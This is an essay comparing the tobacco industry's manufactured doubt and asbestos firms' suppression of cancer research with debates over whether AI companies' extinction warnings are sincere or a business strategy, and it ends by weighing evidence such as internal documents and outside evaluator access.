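An outsider who can't judge which experts are better informed can still ask who profits from each answer. That question was worth asking about tobacco and asbestos, because cigarette companies made experts look more divided than they were, and asbestos companies withheld results that might have brought researchers to agree sooner. AI is a stranger case because some of the most alarming statements come from people who build it, and critics suspect them of exaggerating.

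### The cigarette companies' campaign

In December 1953, soon after Wynder and Graham reported that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, organised the meeting, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to two of the firm's memos from that month, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and the firm's staff regretted that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health".

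John Hill, who ran the firm, had quit smoking in the early 1940s for his health. He doubted that advertising would help the companies, because people knew advertisers had something to sell but thought scientists were disinterested. Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, describes how Hill and his colleagues decided against personal attacks on researchers and blanket promises of safety. Instead, they looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, especially critics of statistical methods and people with another explanation for cancer. Some scientists, including Fisher and Berkson, had such doubts without the industry's help.

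On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text, much of which was accurate or at least arguable. Eminent doctors had questioned the mouse experiments, and authorities did not yet agree about the cause of lung cancer, since neither of the big cohort studies had reported. But the companies also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." Readers could not check that statement against medical journals, because it was about what the companies believed.

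Tobacco companies' public claims can be checked against their internal documents, which came out decades later through lawsuits. In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading scientists inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman of Reynolds called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence for them "scant". He added that the company had left much of its own data unpublished, partly because the data concerned substances that might cause cancer. The next year Reynolds assured a schoolteacher that medical science had been unable to establish that smoking directly caused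 any disease.

It is less certain that the executives were lying in January 1954. Teague was one junior employee, and an industry lawyer later said that many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. By 1963, Reynolds no longer had that excuse.

The companies had also promised to pay for research. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and chose Clarence Cook Little to head its scientific board. In 1955 Little told a television interviewer that if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the public would hear of it immediately. But in a 1960 court case he testified that the committee had never studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer and such a study would waste time.

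The council's money influenced what its grantees studied far more than what they believed. In a 1989 survey of these scientists, only one in six thought their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health, yet the vast majority believed that smoking caused serious disease.

Some executives described the strategy in writing. Trinity College's *Fake News* quotes a Brown & Williamson document whose unknown author wrote, "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described the industry's strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wanted the industry to promote the theory that smokers differ from non-smokers in their constitution. Thirteen years earlier, Cornfield and his colleagues had calculated that such a difference would have to be implausibly common to explain smokers' higher rate of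 lung cancer.

It's hard to measure how much the campaign achieved. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1958 the figure for a similar question was 44%. Public opinion barely moved while the results of two large cohort studies came out and specialists came to agree. The campaign probably contributed, but so did the habits of newspapers and the fact that many people smoked.

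In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" on its website, but a few months later a representative wrote to the US financial regulator that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the tobacco companies in a US government racketeering case and ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the corrections first appeared in major newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* describes.

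### What asbestos companies kept out of print

Asbestos companies controlled much of the research on asbestos, so they could suppress findings in a way cigarette companies couldn't. Several of them paid for experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, and its director, Leroy Gardner, could not publish the results without their permission. In 1943 Gardner told the manufacturer Johns-Manville that 9 of 11 mice that had breathed white asbestos had developed tumours, but he died in 1946 without publishing the result.

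Two years later the companies reviewed a report on the laboratory's asbestos work. The asbestos company Keasbey & Mattison (1948) wrote in a confidential letter to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at another asbestos company, Johns-Manville, that the report belonged to those who had paid for the experiments. It wanted the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour) deleted because the tumour experiments were inconclusive. The version that Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, published in 1951 left out the mouse cancers.

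In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, Schepers (1995) recalls finding slides of the mouse tumours at Saranac in 1949, when he was a visiting doctor from South Africa. He also found a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers with cancer, two of whom had mesothelioma. When he mentioned these findings to the medical directors of two Quebec asbestos clinics, they were astonished. He returned to the laboratory about a month later and found the slides missing from the files. Vorwald said he had been reprimanded for letting "a foreigner" see them. Brown then flew to South Africa to try to retrieve the report Schepers had sent to his government.

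Schepers later ran the laboratory, and 46 years after that first visit he wrote his account to defend Gardner. He was answering Philip Enterline, who suspected that the tumours were benign growths of a kind common in mice. This is difficult to settle because the slides are missing. Gardner's notes, which Schepers reproduces, describe one tumour that had spread to the liver and spleen, but they also contain question marks.

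"Inconclusive" was a fair description of the experiment. Gardner had used only 11 mice, from a strain prone to tumours, with no proper control group, and he wanted to repeat the work with resistant mice. When the laboratory finally did so in the early 1950s, about 17 of 179 exposed mice (9.5%) had tumours after 14 months, compared with about 10 of 181 others (5.5%). That difference could easily be due to chance. By the end of the study, according to Schepers, the risk among the exposed mice was 5.7 times as high, but nobody published that result either.

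The companies could therefore have sincerely thought in 1948 that the mouse evidence was weak. But other scientists, who then had few human cases to study, couldn't judge the evidence for themselves or try to replicate it.

The British asbestos company Turner & Newall tried to stop Richard Doll from publishing his 1955 study of lung cancer among its workers. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, credits Doll with publishing it anyway, but notes that he had changed earlier drafts to suggest that dust controls had removed the hazard. Some historians think he did this under pressure. The attempt to stop the paper became public only about thirty years later, and Doll stated in an affidavit for asbestos litigation that the company had always cooperated with him.

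In 1965 Doll and company staff reported that the special dangers of the work might have disappeared, though they could not yet say so with confidence. That year the company's medical officer, Bill Kerns, resigned, in part because it had refused to let him publish cases of mesothelioma. When scientists blamed blue asbestos for that disease in the early 1960s, the company denied using it in its products. In the 1970s the epidemiologist Julian Peto began to suspect white asbestos, the factory's main material. Tweedale found that the company then started finding evidence that it had used some blue asbestos after all.

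Lilienfeld (1991) concludes in *The silence* that the industry and many of its insurers systematically developed and then suppressed information about asbestos and cancer. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further and says there was never a legitimate scientific debate about the link. That seems too strong for the 1940s, because long latency, few patients and the general rise in lung cancer would have made the question hard even for researchers with full access to the records. Suppression made it harder and probably added years to the dispute.

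### A test for manufactured doubt

One test for manufactured doubt, drawn from these documents, is whether people knew that the evidence for a danger was stronger than they said in public. By that test, RJ Reynolds was manufacturing doubt by 1963, because Rodgman's report and the letter to the schoolteacher can't both have been honest accounts of the company's view. Keasbey & Mattison's letter is a harder case, because the company considered the mouse tumours inconclusive even in private. The test should therefore cover hiding evidence as well as lying about it.

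Someone who sincerely rejects good evidence is mistaken but isn't manufacturing doubt, even if they have money at stake. Showing that someone was insincere requires private papers, and lawyers obtained most of those from the tobacco and asbestos industries long after scientists had settled whether the products were harmful.

By the same test, an AI company would be manufacturing alarm if its leaders privately thought the danger was much smaller than they said.

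### Warnings from inside the AI companies

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with many academics, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement of July 2026, was longer and more specific, and warned that companies might be close to automating AI research. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

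In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

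Many people find such warnings credible because they seem to go against the speakers' interests. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger kept his, but weeks before his employer planned to go public, he said openly that it could not control what it was trying to build. A cigarette executive who said anything similar in 1954 would have seriously risked his career.

Warnings have also cost the companies sales. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the US government began to control which models companies could release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later had to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

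But a warning about AI also implies that the product is powerful. The warning that cigarettes cause cancer gives smokers a reason to stop buying them, whereas a warning that AI may soon do the work of AI researchers gives investors a reason to buy shares. Some people called Hubinger's post "fear marketing" for this reason.

### Extinction talk as a strategy

AlgorithmWatch makes the fullest case for suspicion in its April 2026 article. It argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method, and that their executives talk about a future harm to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other problems that researchers have already documented. It says this also lets the executives present themselves as the only people able to control what they have made.

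The argument relies mainly on events in 2023. In March, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. None of the executives who signed the call then paused. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to weaken the Act.

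This order of events fits the theory, but it fits others too. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 placed extra duties on companies that make the most powerful models, which is a surprising result for a campaign to escape regulation. AlgorithmWatch has no equivalent of the Hill & Knowlton memos, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. It also points out that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe, when it might have been expected to do the opposite if frightening people were good for business.

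A company's failure to pause is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. In an invented example, two companies each expect to earn $50 billion if both race ahead. If both slow down, each earns $40 billion and values the extra safety at another $20 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $10 billion and gains almost no safety, because its rival carries on and earns $90 billion. Both would rather slow down together than race, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. A company would therefore keep going whether it feared catastrophe or was only pretending to.

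AlgorithmWatch's argument is stronger when it compares how technology companies treat different harms. In a 2026 court case about addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak, much as the cigarette companies had. Companies being sued over present harms have an obvious reason to prefer talking about the future.

### Money on both sides

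Many people would gain from reassurance. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could cost investors a lot. A company can also warn about AI in general while resisting a particular law. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote a letter opposing the California AI bill that members of Congress had also criticised, and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

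OpenAI's letter is some evidence for the suspicious reading, because a company that feared catastrophe might be expected to accept an imperfect law. It isn't conclusive, since a person can think AI is dangerous and still think a bill is badly designed.

Donors who worry about AI pay for much of the research on its dangers, so a safety researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would weaken the case for their own next grant. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried experts together, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey of national security professionals. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

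The tobacco council's grants suggest looking for questions that nobody funds. The 2023 project is mildly reassuring in this respect, because Open Philanthropy funded the sceptics as well as the worried participants, and the published results include the sceptics' arguments.

Commercial interests probably explain only a small part of the disagreement among experts, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters with no AI products to defend.

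### What would separate the two readings

Internal documents would be the best evidence. If executives who warn of extinction tell colleagues they don't believe it, AlgorithmWatch is right about them. The little evidence that has emerged so far suggests the opposite. Coxon and Hubinger, who both worked at Anthropic, described the danger in starker terms than companies usually do. In the tobacco industry, too, scientists were more worried in private than their employers were in public. But people who already fear AI are more likely to take safety jobs at Anthropic, so Coxon and Hubinger's views may not be representative of other employees'.

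Statements people made before they had anything to sell are also informative. Amodei and Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Amodei helped to found Anthropic. He can hardly have invented the concern in 2023 to influence a European law, though it may have become more useful to him since 2016.

A third check is whether companies do things that would be foolish if they were bluffing. *Pacing the Frontier* asked its signatories to give up nothing, so someone who was bluffing could also have signed it. In September 2026 Amodei went somewhat further. He promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems, of the kind employees have, and said they could report on incidents, according to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*. If Anthropic keeps that promise, outsiders will be able to compare what it knows with what it says, which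 nobody could do with the Saranac Laboratory in 1948. If it restricts what the evaluators may publish, people should trust its other statements less.

Even good evidence that the speakers are sincere would show only what they believe. The experts who recommended mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976 were sincere, but the epidemic did not occur.

Evidence of a selfish motive shows just as little about whether a warning is true. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning carries no information, and someone who put the risk at 5% beforehand should still put it at 5% afterwards. Lowering the estimate because the company stands to gain would be a mistake, since the company would also stand to gain if the warning were true. The life insurers who were turning away asbestos workers by 1918 were protecting their own money, and they were right that the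 work was dangerous.
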